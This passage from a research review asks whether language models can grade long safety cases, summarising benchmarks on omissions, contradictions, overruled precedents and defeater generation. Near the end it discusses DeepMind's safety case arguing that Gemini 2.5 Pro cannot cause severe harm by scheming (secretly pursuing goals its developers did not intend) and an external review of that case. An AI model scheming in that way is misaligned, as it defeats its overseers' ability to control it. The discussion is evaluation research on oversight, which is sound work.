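Part of the cause may be that models tend to write short replies, so they stop listing errors before they have reported them all. On English-to-German translations, Sonnet's error lists for whole documents averaged about 300 tokens. When it graded the same documents in segments, the lists totaled about 1,000. Domhan and Zhu note that 99% of the replies in a large collection of ordinary chats are shorter than 516 tokens, so models' training may have included few tasks that call for a long list. Newer models write much longer replies and may be less prone to this problem, but these experiments don't include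 them.

Two remedies largely worked:

- **Focus Sentence Prompting.** The grader receives the whole text but marks errors in only one sentence per call. The number of errors became much steadier across lengths, the rankings held up, and on whole documents and batches the marked passages matched the human annotations better.
- **Fine-tuning.** The researchers trained GPT-4o on about 43,000 annotated examples of all three lengths. It then marked a steady number of errors and ranked the systems well. On segments and single documents it marked fewer errors than the other methods, so a longer list of errors is not always a better one.

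Showing the grader five worked examples of similar length barely helped. Asking for an overall score as well as a list of errors fixed the rankings only when the grader also worked sentence by sentence.

A model that grades one sentence at a time can't mark an omission when a translator leaves out a whole sentence, because it is never run on the missing sentence. This limitation matters for safety cases. The study also did not test errors that involve several parts of a document, such as inconsistent terms.

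The method would also be expensive for a long document. At 20 words a sentence, a 500-page case has about 12,500 sentences. Sending all 333,000 tokens with each sentence would use about 4.2 billion tokens and cost $33,000 at Claude Fable 5.2's input price, before any discount for reused text. Going page by page would cost about $1,300, but Domhan and Zhu did not test units as large as a page, and models might start stopping early again.

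### How far the evidence reaches

The 333,000-token safety case is longer than the inputs in all of the studies that report lengths.

| Study | What the grader judged | Input length in tokens | How many times longer the safety case is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domhan and Zhu | translations | 2,713 on average in the longest setting | 123 |
| Chen and colleagues | reports, surveys and other long texts | 9,250 per text on average | 36 |
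| Xu and colleagues | short answers | sources up to nearly 10,000 | 33 |
| Subramanian | short answers | sources up to about 64,000 | 5 |
| Tang and colleagues | short answers | sources up to about 128,000 | 2.6 |

The studies with the longest inputs are the least like a safety case review, because the grader only had to judge a short answer. LongJudgeBench is the most similar to one, and a few of its inputs are much longer than average. Its longest DeepResearch Bench report has about 158,000 tokens, and the four surveys on a SurGE topic add up to about 115,000. But half of the DeepResearch Bench reports are shorter than 9,605 tokens, and Chen and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for the longest ones.

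The experts' task also differed from a regulator's. On RealDeepResearch they scored structure, presentation and bias, but did not check every fact. On the other reports and surveys they mostly rated qualities such as coverage, insight and readability. A safety case can score well on all of these even if the tests it relies on left out helicopters.

LongJudgeBench did not test any Claude or Gemini models as graders, or any OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.2. GPT-5.6's results stayed steady up to 64K tokens, which is a good reason to expect current models to do better than those graders when they check a single claim against a long test report. Their accuracy when judging a whole document of 333,000 tokens can only be extrapolated from measurements on texts that are mostly less than a tenth as long.

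## Finding omissions, contradictions and faulty reasoning in long documents

A reviewer can recognise a local flaw, such as a column of figures with the wrong total, from a single passage. Recognising a distant flaw requires comparing two passages, which may be hundreds of pages apart. Omissions are neither local nor distant, because the reviewer has to compare the document with something outside it to find them.

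| Flaw | Example in the air traffic case | What the reviewer has to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statement | a table of test results adds up incorrectly | one passage with itself or with general knowledge |
| Contradiction | chapter 2 promises a two-minute warning, chapter 9 promises 90 seconds | two passages |
| Overturned statement | a change note withdraws a test that an earlier chapter relies on | two passages, in the right order |
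| Faulty reasoning | tests with airliners support a claim about all aircraft | a claim and its evidence, near or far apart |
| Omission | no chapter covers radar failure | the document and a list of what it should contain |

Long inputs should most hurt the search for flaws that involve passages far apart, because the number of possible pairs of sentences grows with the square of the length. A 500-page case with 12,500 sentences has about 78 million pairs that might contradict each other, compared with 12,500 single sentences that might be wrong.

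### Missing lines, with the original at hand

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested the easiest kind of omission in *AbsenceBench*. They removed about 10% of the lines in poems, the numbers in sequences, and the changed lines in proposed software edits. The model received the complete text and the shortened copy, about 5,000 tokens in all, and had to list what was missing. The scores are F1, so they don't separate the catch rate from the false alarm rate.

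| Model | Poems | Numbers | Software edits | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |

A simple program could find the deleted lines perfectly. The models were also much better at finding inserted lines than deleted ones. When the inserted lines were about Harry Potter, the three models tested scored about 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on software edits. Lines about Harry Potter are conspicuous in a poem, though, which may explain part of the difference.

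Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss deleted lines because attention works by giving weight to tokens, and a deleted line leaves none. To test this, they put the words "missing line" wherever they had deleted something. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on software edits rose from 35.7 to 64.9. The result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since a marker showing where each gap is would help any reader.

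Longer inputs made the task harder for poems, where length accounted for about 55% of the variation in scores, averaged over three models, compared with 19% for numbers and 8% for software edits. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle with safety cases, where a reviewer may be looking for a single gap.

The leaderboard on the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* also covers 14 models and has the same top four, so it offers no evidence about newer models. Current models may do far better, especially if they can run a program to compare the complete original with the version that has omissions. But a reviewer of a safety case has no complete original to compare it with.

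### Missing facts, with only the source at hand

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) gives the grader less help. The grader sees the transcript of a medical consultation and a clinical note based on it, but not the complete note. The researchers made 293 notes that each lack one fact from the transcript, such as an allergy, and 202 with something added or altered. They also used 112 sound notes to measure false alarms.

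The first test used eight simple graders, all based on one GPT model without reasoning. When comparing a flawed note with a sound version of the same note, the best of these graders scored the flawed one lower in 94% of pairs if something had been added or altered, but in only 63% if something was missing. Guessing would give 50%. The next table shows how the graders did on single notes, which is what a real reviewer faces.

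| Grader | Catch rate for omissions | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the note a score, eight times | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Answers yes or no, eight times | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Lists the facts in the transcript, then checks each against the note | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Does the same within one call, with reasoning | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The yes-or-no grader has the highest catch rate, but it also rejects almost a third of the sound notes. The two graders that list facts do better because they replace an open question ("is anything missing?") with many closed ones ("does the note record the allergy?"). When Fox and colleagues gave a grader the list but still asked for one overall score, the grader achieved only about a third of the improvement. The rest came from requiring a verdict on each fact.

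Even the best method missed most of the omissions, although it caught 58.9% of those graded critical. It caught 53.3% of omissions when the fact was removed from the note completely, but only 7.0% when the note still restated it in full under another heading. A grader could similarly fail to notice that a safety case's summary cites a trial that no chapter reports.

One Gemini model did better than chance. Simply asked to score notes for accuracy and completeness, it caught about 20% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of at most 3.6%. Human reviewers also miss many errors. In an experiment by Biro and co-authors, cited by Fox and colleagues, doctors checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors, with similar rates for omissions and wrong statements.

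### Knowing what should be there

A grader can find omissions in a clinical note by comparing it with the transcript, but a safety case has no such source. The grader must either be given a list of what the safety case should contain or write one itself, and models are worse at writing complete lists than at judging single items.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, gave models a list of 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Some questions asked whether one word fits the rule, and others asked for all the words that fit. Across four sizes of Qwen2.5, F1 on single words rose from 0.60 for the smallest to 0.77 for the largest, while F1 on complete lists was lower, rising from 0.26 to 0.48. Models reviewing lists also caught wrong entries more often than missing ones. After subtracting the rate at which they objected to correct lists,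 they caught 30% of planted extra entries and 9% of planted omissions, though the 9% could be due to chance.

Reasoning before answering almost removed the first problem for GPT-5.1, shrinking its gap between judging and listing from 0.26 to 0.01. But a short rule settles every case in this task, and there is no such rule for deciding which hazards an air traffic control centre must consider. A regulator would therefore be wiser to supply the list of hazards, for example from a safety standard or past accidents.

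### Invented content in place of an absence

A grader with a good list of what a document should contain can still miss an omission by inventing the missing item. If asked where the case describes a radar failure test, for example, it might report a test that nobody carried out.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, measured how often models make up answers to questions about documents. He generated the documents from a database, so that he knew every fact in them, and asked 35 open models questions about them. Some questions were about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or details that a particular document leaves out. The fabrication rate is the share of these questions that a model got wrong, usually by making up an answer.

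Roig tested 26 of the models at both 32K and 128K tokens. From 32K to 128K, overall accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points, and the fabrication rate rose in 19 of the 26 models. He also tested 11 models at 200K. Each score below comes from the model's most accurate configuration at that length.

| Model | Accuracy, 32K | 128K | 200K | Fabrication, 32K | 128K | 200K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
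| DeepSeek V3.1 | 95.5 | 90.5 | not tested | 6.4 | 7.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 93.9 | 87.9 | 82.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| GLM 4.6 | 93.3 | 85.8 | 37.7 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.6 | 38.4 | not tested | 41.7 | 53.9 | not tested |

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next look almost equally reliable at 32K tokens, but at 200K GLM 4.6 gets most questions about things missing from the document wrong. A model's fabrication rate on short documents can therefore be a very poor guide to its rate on long ones.

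A model can be good at finding facts and still invent them. Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of questions about facts in a single document at 32K, yet its fabrication rate was 53%. None of the leading commercial models were tested, so their rates at these lengths may be much lower.

### Contradictions

Contradictions are the clearest example of a flaw that involves distant parts of a document. In 2023, Li, Raheja and Kumar tested four models on ContraDoc, a collection of news articles, stories and encyclopedia entries that contradict themselves. GPT-4 did best but was still unreliable, especially on contradictions that depend on context.

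Sclar, Tsvetkov and Ahuja (2025), in *Finding Flawed Fictions*, tested models on plot holes in short stories. Their method takes a fact from the first act of a story and rewrites the later acts as if that fact were false. In one example, a story set on a "late October afternoon" later mentions morning mist and blooming branches. People checked that each altered story contradicts itself. A model has to classify each story as containing such an error or not and, if it does, identify the sentences on both sides of the contradiction.

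The short stories average 731 words and the long ones 2,703. The false alarm rates in the table are calculated from the precision and recall that Sclar and colleagues report. The last two columns show how often a model both flagged a flawed story and pointed to the right sentences. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Catch rate, short | Catch rate, long | False alarm rate, short | False alarm rate, long | Right sentences, short | Right sentences, long |
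|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 83 | 77 | 31 | 64 | 64 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 87 | 81 | 41 | 70 | 72 | 46 |
| o1, medium effort | 42 | 29 | 2 | 9 | 32 | 12 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 57 | 84 | 31 | 93 | 25 | 6 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's catch rate barely changed on longer stories, but its false alarm rate doubled. It flagged 77% of the flawed long stories but identified the contradiction in only 33% of them, so more than half of the flawed stories it flagged were flagged for the wrong reason. o3-mini flagged nearly every long story. Catch rates for whole documents can therefore greatly overstate how well a model finds errors unless testers also check its reasons.

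Nine students of English, reading only the short stories, caught 64% of the flawed ones with a false alarm rate of about 12%. They mostly overlooked details, while the models more often misread what they had found, for instance by treating a character's lie as a contradiction or miscounting who was still alive. People who checked 37 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's apparent false alarms judged eight of them justified, and the researchers left such stories out of the final scores.

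Adding a second model call to check each proposed plot hole lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's false alarm rate on short stories from 31% to 15%, but it also lowered the catch rate from 83% to 63%. o1 did slightly worse at high reasoning effort than at low.

Length may not explain the whole difference between the two sets, because the long stories come from another collection and are all fairy tales. Within the short set, 13 of 14 models did worse on longer stories, but the correlations were weak.

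Summarising a document can introduce contradictions that weren't in the original. In one story, a dragon falls asleep for a year, his brothers wake him, and he chases a prince. Claude 3.5 Haiku's summary left out the waking, so the dragon seemed to chase the prince while still asleep. A grader that works from a summarised safety case might report a similar contradiction that the full text resolves.

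### Statements overturned later

A later part of a document can withdraw an earlier statement that still looks sound when read on its own. Court rulings are a natural test because a court sometimes overrules its own precedent, declaring that an earlier decision is no longer binding.

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, collected 236 pairs of cases from the US Supreme Court. They gave five models the full text of the later case, which has a median length of 17,607 words, or about 23,500 tokens, and asked three questions:

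- Which case or cases did this one overrule?
- Did this case overrule that one? (The answer is always yes.)
- Did the earlier case overrule the later one? (The answer is always no.)

| Model | Names every overruled case | Confirms the overruling | Rejects the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |

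The answers to the second question show how often models catch an overruling. Perfect scores on the third question are weak evidence about false alarms, because models can reject the reversed claim from the dates alone. A better test would use cases that the opinion cites without overruling. In their answers to the first question, models did confuse such cases with overruled ones. They also named only one case when the court had overruled several, and sometimes named a case that the text never mentions.

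Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right cases 173 times without help but confirmed only 100 overrulings when asked directly. It answered "unknown" 131 times, an option the first question didn't offer. GPT-5 answered "unknown" only three times but wrongly denied 55 overrulings. A regulator might prefer Gemini's kind of failure, since an "unknown" shows which cases a person should check.

Zhang and colleagues give results by the date of the case but not by length. GPT-5's accuracy on the first question was 82% for cases since 1954 and 35% for those before 1882. They attribute the gap to unfamiliar legal language. Models may also have memorized famous modern rulings during training, and that wouldn't help with a new safety case.

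The task is easier than it sounds because the later court decision explicitly overrules the earlier one, so a model can answer without reading the earlier decision. In a safety case, the grader would have to connect a change note withdrawing a test with every chapter that relies on that test.

### Wrong statements and faulty arguments

A grader can spot some wrong statements using only general knowledge. Fox and colleagues tested the best of their eight simple graders on 300 medical texts from MEDEC, a collection in which doctors had labelled the errors. Each flawed text contains one wrong statement, and the grader had no other document to check it against. It caught 51.3% of the flawed texts with a false alarm rate of 10%. The same grader caught only 8.3% of the omissions in clinical notes, so the kind of flaw matters a great deal even in short texts.

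Errors in technical arguments are harder to find. SPOT, a benchmark published by Son and colleagues in 2025, contains 83 scientific papers with 91 errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3 did best in the original tests. It found 21.1% of the known errors, but only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among them. That is about 15 other reports for every match, though some of those may have been real errors that nobody had recorded. The 6.1% also can't be used to work out a false alarm rate, because it doesn't show how many sound passages o3 left alone. Current models are far ahead of o3, so both figures are mainly of historical interest.

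Faulty reasoning can sit within a short passage, as when one line of a derivation doesn't follow from the line before, or span distant parts of a document, as when a conclusion claims more than a table in an appendix supports. Defeaters in safety cases, such as the missing helicopters, often span distant parts.

### Whether distant flaws suffer more from length

Roig's study has the most direct evidence. It separates questions about one document from questions that require combining several, for example by counting or comparing entries. The open model Qwen3 Coder 480B scored about 93% on both kinds at 32K tokens, but at 200K it scored 81.7% on single-document questions and 60.7% on multi-document ones. Roig reports the same pattern across the models he tested.

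This supports the expectation, though a longer input also contains more documents to combine. That made the questions about several documents harder in themselves, while those about one document mostly just had more text around them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also located about half as many plot holes in the longer stories, which fits the expectation, but that study had no local flaws for comparison.

Length can also make graders miss local flaws. Translation errors are usually visible in one sentence and its original, yet the graders that Domhan and Zhu tested marked fewer of them as the input grew. A grader that has to list every error must search the whole text, even if it can recognise each error from a single passage.

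A cleaner test would place the same two contradictory statements on neighbouring pages and then hundreds of pages apart, and repeat this in documents of several lengths. None of these studies did so, so nobody can yet say how much of the drop in performance comes from the distance between the statements and how much from the amount of text to search.

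## Language models as reviewers of safety cases

A safety case reviewer has to look for every kind of flaw and decide which are serious enough to justify rejecting the case, whereas tests of omissions or contradictions cover only one kind at a time. Researchers have begun to give language models parts of the reviewer's job, but mostly with safety cases that would fit on a few pages.

### How experts review a safety case

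The standard for Goal Structuring Notation diagrams sets out a review in four stages. Yu and colleagues trace it to Tim Kelly's work.

1. **Understand the argument.** Reviewers identify the claims, the reasoning and the evidence, and trace each claim to whatever supports it.
2. **Check its form.** They look for circular arguments, claims with no support, and evidence with no clear role.
3. **Check that it says enough.** They ask whether the wording is complete and unambiguous, and whether the accompanying documents explain the context.
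4. **Try to defeat it.** They ask whether the premises, taken together, are enough to support the conclusion, and look for defeaters.

The stages get harder, and each depends on the ones before. In the air traffic example, a reviewer at the first stage would link the claim of a two-minute warning to the test report. At the second, the reviewer would notice if the claim about controllers had no evidence. At the third, the reviewer would ask what counts as a "dangerous approach". The reviewer would ask only at the fourth stage whether old recordings of airliners are good evidence about traffic that now includes helicopters.

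The first two stages need the whole argument, because a reviewer can't conclude that a claim is unsupported without checking every place where its support might be. They don't need the evidence. If the developer has drawn the argument as a diagram, these stages may not need the full text either. The third stage often needs documents that the case cites but doesn't include. The fourth needs the evidence and knowledge of the world as well, since a developer who overlooked the helicopter base would not have mentioned it.

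A grader that receives only a 333,000-token case could therefore attempt all of the first two stages and part of the third. At the fourth, it could find only the weaknesses that the text happens to reveal.

### Four models review four small cases

Yu and colleagues turned the four stages into instructions for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They wrote the review rules as predicates, which are short formulas with slots to fill in. Issue(E, D) records the label and text of a faulty element, Description explains the problem, and Suggest proposes a repair. At the fourth stage, Defeaters records a doubt and the element it challenges.

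One case concerns a pump that lets patients give themselves painkillers. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported that element G3, the claim that the pump's makers have dealt with the danger of overdosing, had no evidence. Its suggestion to add test results or a hazard analysis was also correct.

The formulas serve as a template for what the model should report and in what order. No program checks them, even though they are written in logical notation.

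The researchers used five published cases, drawn by people, about cars, the pump and a messaging server. The models reviewed four, and the fifth served as a worked example. The cases have 24 to 76 elements each. At 20 words per element, the largest is about 2,000 tokens, or 0.6% of a 500-page case, so the results provide no evidence about the effect of length.

Each model reviewed each case at each stage five times with each of three kinds of instructions, for a total of 960 reviews. The simplest instructions only described the stage. The second kind added the step-by-step rules, and the third also added the worked example.

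The models also gave each case a mark from 1 (perfect) to 5 (totally flawed). The average marks all fell between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models disagreed about which cases deserved the better marks. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. The values ran from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve were negative. Fleiss' kappa treats marks of 2 and 3 as disagreeing as much as marks of 1 and 5, so it may understate the models' agreement, but a regulator still could not rely on marks like these.

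### How good the reviews were

No public set of expert reviews exists for these cases, so Yu and colleagues could not calculate a catch rate or a false alarm rate. Instead, they scored the models' reviews by hand for informativeness (how concretely each review explained itself), coherence (how free it was of invented content) and usefulness (how much it would help the case's developer). Two of the researchers scored a sample and agreed on guidelines. One of them then scored all 960 reviews alone, so the results reflect one person's judgment.

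Step-by-step rules made a large difference. On a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst, DeepSeek-R1's average over the three qualities improved from 2.92 to 2.02, and GPT-4o's from 3.59 to 2.33. The worked example added almost no further benefit, improving DeepSeek-R1's average to 1.95 but worsening GPT-4o's to 2.49.

The usefulness scores are the most relevant to a regulator. These are for the reviews with the rules and the worked example:

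| Model | Understand the argument | Check its form | Check that it says enough | Try to defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.05 | 2.35 | 3.75 | 3.15 |
| GPT-4o | 3.15 | 2.55 | 3.45 | 3.35 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.55 |

Three of the four models were clearly most useful at checking form, the stage that conventional software could most easily take over. When trying to defeat the argument, DeepSeek-R1 scored an almost perfect 1.1 for informativeness but only 3.0 for usefulness. It explained its points concretely, but they were only moderately helpful.

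A safety case for Baidu's self-driving software cites the same test logs in support of two claims. In one of its defeaters, DeepSeek-R1 objected that the logs may not support both claims if they don't cover both design and operation. That is reasonable, but a reviewer could say something similar about almost any shared evidence without opening it. The model had no way to find out whether these logs do cover both, which is the useful question.

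The lack of supporting documents also caused false alarms. At the third stage, the models often criticised a case for citing valid documents that they hadn't received. A full-length case that cites nearly 400 documents would give a grader many more chances to make this mistake.

Two of the cases contained real flaws of form. Some of their elements shared a label, which the standard forbids, and some claims had no support. The models reliably found at least half of the repeated labels, but they didn't reliably find all of them, and they missed some of the unsupported claims. A short program could find every repeated label. Because two elements in the pump case are labelled G3, Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both lacked evidence when only one did.

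Detailed instructions can also narrow what a model looks for. Three of the models noticed elements whose labels broke the standard's naming rules when given the simplest instructions, but sometimes stopped reporting these elements when given the step-by-step rules.

Yu and colleagues conclude that models can help human reviewers but not replace them. All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current ones would probably miss fewer labels and invent less. But a better model would not supply the missing documents, and without reference judgements nobody could measure how much better its reviews were.

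### Generating defeaters

Other researchers have tested models on the fourth stage alone. In the study by Gohar and Lutz (2024), in *CoDefeater*, GPT-3.5 received one claim at a time and had to list every reason to doubt it. It had no description of the system, no evidence and no examples. The researchers compared its answers with defeaters that experts had already written for two cases:

- The first case argues that a protection system will stop unstable particle beams from damaging the Large Hadron Collider at CERN. It supplied 61 claims and 103 defeaters.
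- The second argues that a small drone has enough battery charge to complete its mission. It supplied 6 claims and 20 defeaters.

In both cases, the model fully matched more than half of the experts' defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. That is a high catch rate for an old model given so little information, although the partial matches could reflect generous scoring.

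The 17 defeaters GPT-3.5 missed are more informative. Many of them challenged an unstated assumption behind the claim. One claim about the collider was that the protection system reacts to the loss of a 10 MHz signal. An expert had asked whether that was the right signal to monitor, since a similar signal from elsewhere might mislead the system. GPT-3.5 raised doubts about the claim as worded but didn't question the choice of signal. The helicopter defeater is similar, because the claim about warning times rests on the unstated assumption that the recordings resemble current traffic.

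When asked for more defeaters in the drone case, the model came up with five that the researchers had overlooked but then judged feasible. In one of them, the drone uses extra power to dodge repeated interference, such as bird attacks, which do happen. The model also produced redundant and far-fetched ideas, including defeaters about budget constraints. Gohar and Lutz don't say what share of its suggestions were worthless, so the study has no equivalent of a false alarm rate.

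*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) gives a better idea of how much sorting is needed. Viger and his colleagues used GPT-4 to generate 171 defeaters for parts of the collider case and of a case for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one ahead. Reviewers found that about 52% stated concretely what the flaw was, where in the case it applied and why it mattered. Only about 5% were beyond repair. In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while working on safety cases and added about 32% of its suggestions. About 30% of the defeaters in that study came only from the model and 23% only from the practitioners.

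### Experts disagree about which defeaters are good

Testing a grader on defeaters requires reference judgements of the defeaters' quality, but experts' judgements differ a great deal. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) compares two reviewers' ratings of the defeaters that Viger's group generated. The reviewers rated the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater as 0 (missing or unacceptable), 1 (generic) or 2 (specific and reasonable).

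Agreement between two raters is usually measured with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The reviewers gave the same rating to the "why" of 42 of the 75 cruise control defeaters, or 56%. But both gave mostly 2s, so two people rating at random in the same proportions would agree 57% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.56 − 0.57) ÷ (1 − 0.57), or about −0.02.

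| Part of the defeater | Kappa, cruise control | Kappa, collider |
|---|---|---|
| What | 0.383 | 0.167 |
| Where | 0.442 | 0.329 |
| Why | −0.024 | 0.147 |

The reviewers agreed most about where a defeater applied, which is closest to a matter of fact, and least about why it mattered. In the study by Gohar and Lutz, by contrast, two reviewers reached a kappa of 0.81, but they only had to decide whether a model's defeater matched one on the experts' list, which is much easier than judging whether the defeater is any good.

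Rohlinger and colleagues then trained small classifiers to rate defeaters. The classifiers used text features from BERT, a language model from 2018, and the position of the attacked claim in the argument. The researchers trained them mainly on defeaters that the two reviewers had rated alike and tested them on those where the reviewers had disagreed. They report that the classifiers achieved an average F1 of 0.84 and improved agreement by about 40%.

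Both figures are weaker than they seem. The F1 apparently counts a rating as right if it matches either reviewer. Neither reviewer gave a 0 for "what" or "why" in the test set, so whenever they disagreed, one gave a 1 and the other a 2, and a classifier that always answered 2 would match one of them. The best classifier gave a 2 in 92% of cases, while the reviewers did so in 55% and 68%.

The improvement in agreement has a similar explanation. The reviewers' kappa on the test set was as low as −0.50 because the researchers had selected defeaters on which the reviewers disagreed. The classifier's kappa with each reviewer was 0.34 for the "what" of the cruise control defeaters, but between −0.09 and 0.10 for everything else. The rise from −0.50 to about 0 is large, but a kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance.

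### The sceptics and the toolmakers

*Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025), written for NASA, surveyed 14 works on language models and safety arguments. Only eight described a study of how well the models did. Some of those only quizzed a model about the notation, using questions whose answers are in manuals on the internet. Six tested whether a model could reproduce arguments or defeaters that people had written.

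They have two main objections to the second kind of test. The examples were published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small ones from academic papers and lacked much of what certification requires. They conclude that nobody has shown an ability that generalises to full safety arguments in any field.

They also doubt that finding defeaters this way adds much. Some published defeaters, such as a power failure, are hazards that an ordinary safety analysis should already have covered. If a model has learned common patterns of doubt, people might do as well with a checklist of those patterns, but no study has compared the two.

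Graydon and Lehman's deepest concern is about the people who use the tools. Supervising a model is a different task from reviewing a safety case, and nobody knows how well people do it. The two argue that thinking is the hard and expensive part of safety work, and that automation may tempt people to do less of it. Savings do seem possible in drafting. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) had a model write a first draft of one chapter of a nuclear safety document. Experts expected such drafts to halve the effort, but the project did not test review.

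In reply to worries about invented content, Viger argues that the worst his group's tool can do is make engineers too cautious. The tool produces questions for them to consider, so a mistake creates false doubt instead of false confidence. He also presents the tool as an addition to the engineers' own search for defeaters.

This is a good defence of a tool that adds doubts to a list people have already made, but not of a grader. When a grader accepts a safety case, its failure to find a defeater counts in the case's favour, so a missed defeater does create false confidence. Viger's tool could also create it if engineers began to skip their own search. His study of eight practitioners begins to address the questions about human performance, but it didn't measure whether their safety cases became sounder.

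The toolmakers share some of the sceptics' concerns about testing. Diemert, Viger, Joyce and Chechik, who all worked on the defeater tool, wrote a position paper for the 2025 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, titled *One-size-fits-all evaluation of LLMs for safety assurance considered harmful*. According to Yu and colleagues, the four call for better evaluation standards and warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A single score would suit few uses. A brainstorming tool can tolerate a high false alarm rate if people can dismiss bad ideas quickly, while a grader that accepts or rejects cases must catch nearly all serious flaws.

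Graydon and Lehman gave their talk in May 2025. Models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens their more general argument that language models produce text without regard for truth and so can't be trusted with this work. Their objections to the tests still stand, because those objections are about what the researchers measured.

### An expert review of a safety case for AI

AI companies have begun to publish safety cases for their own models, and one of these has had a thorough outside review. Google DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals that its developers didn't intend. The argument has two steps:

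- To cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation.
- Tests show that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, reviewed the case with a method called Assurance 2.0, which requires reviewers to keep looking for doubts until none remains that could change the conclusion. Six people worked on it for about a day a week over three months, or about four person-months. They first read the case separately to avoid influencing each other. They then checked its logic, looked up its sources, worked out how the model might cause harm, and wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case fails.

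They found serious gaps, and reaching each one required different material:

| Finding | What the reviewers needed |
|---|---|
| The case never defines "severe harm" | the case itself |
| It doesn't say whether "internal deployment" means DeepMind or all of Google | the case itself |
| Its sources don't show that basic situational awareness is the right threshold | the cited papers |
| People under ordinary oversight have caused enormous damage without stealth | knowledge of past accidents |
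| It is unclear whether DeepMind used the case to decide on deployment | the company's safety framework and model documentation |
| The tests only weakly support the claim that the model lacks these abilities in real use | the test results and expert judgement |

The fourth finding is an objection to the first step of the argument. If careless people can cause severe harm, an AI model might not need great stealth to do the same. The reviewers cite a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, which crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, and a software error that cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 2012. The Knight Capital loss falls short of the reviewers' own definition of severe harm, which is losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths. The CrowdStrike example is enough, since the crash cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone.

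A current model could probably find the first two gaps if given a checklist that asked for definitions and a description of the system. The review team's pooled notes from the first reading already included many of its main concerns, and members with more relevant experience spotted more of them. A grader that can search could also check the cited papers, which are public. Nobody has reported trying this on the DeepMind case.

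The case is a research paper far shorter than 500 pages, and its length did not make it hard to review. The review still took four person-months. The reviewers spent much of that time producing material the case lacked, such as a description of the system and an analysis of how it might cause harm.

The review is also an imperfect reference judgement. The team set out to show that the system was unsafe, which is a recognised way to counter a developer's bias. They also held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, without knowing whether DeepMind had used it to make one.

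### Evidence that only the developer has

Barrett and colleagues had little contact with DeepMind. The independent evaluator METR has had much better access to Anthropic, and its work shows how much access can matter. In November 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and found that the company had understated how much its AI research was accelerating. In a separate assessment that month, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

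A grader with only the text of the risk report could usefully have compared the report's statements about the pace of research with each other, with Anthropic's earlier reports and with public test results. It could also have flagged any statement that came without figures. But it could not have known what the internal data showed. If the statements were consistent but put the pace too low, even a perfect reader would have had no grounds to correct them.

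The right verdict in such a case is that the text doesn't settle the question, much as Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" about overruled court decisions. An "accept" would be misleading because the regulator might think the grader had confirmed the claim when it had only found nothing against it.

Publishing more doesn't always solve the problem. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers of METR's assessment therefore have to trust METR on those points, and a grader would have to do the same.

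### Weak judgement on short texts

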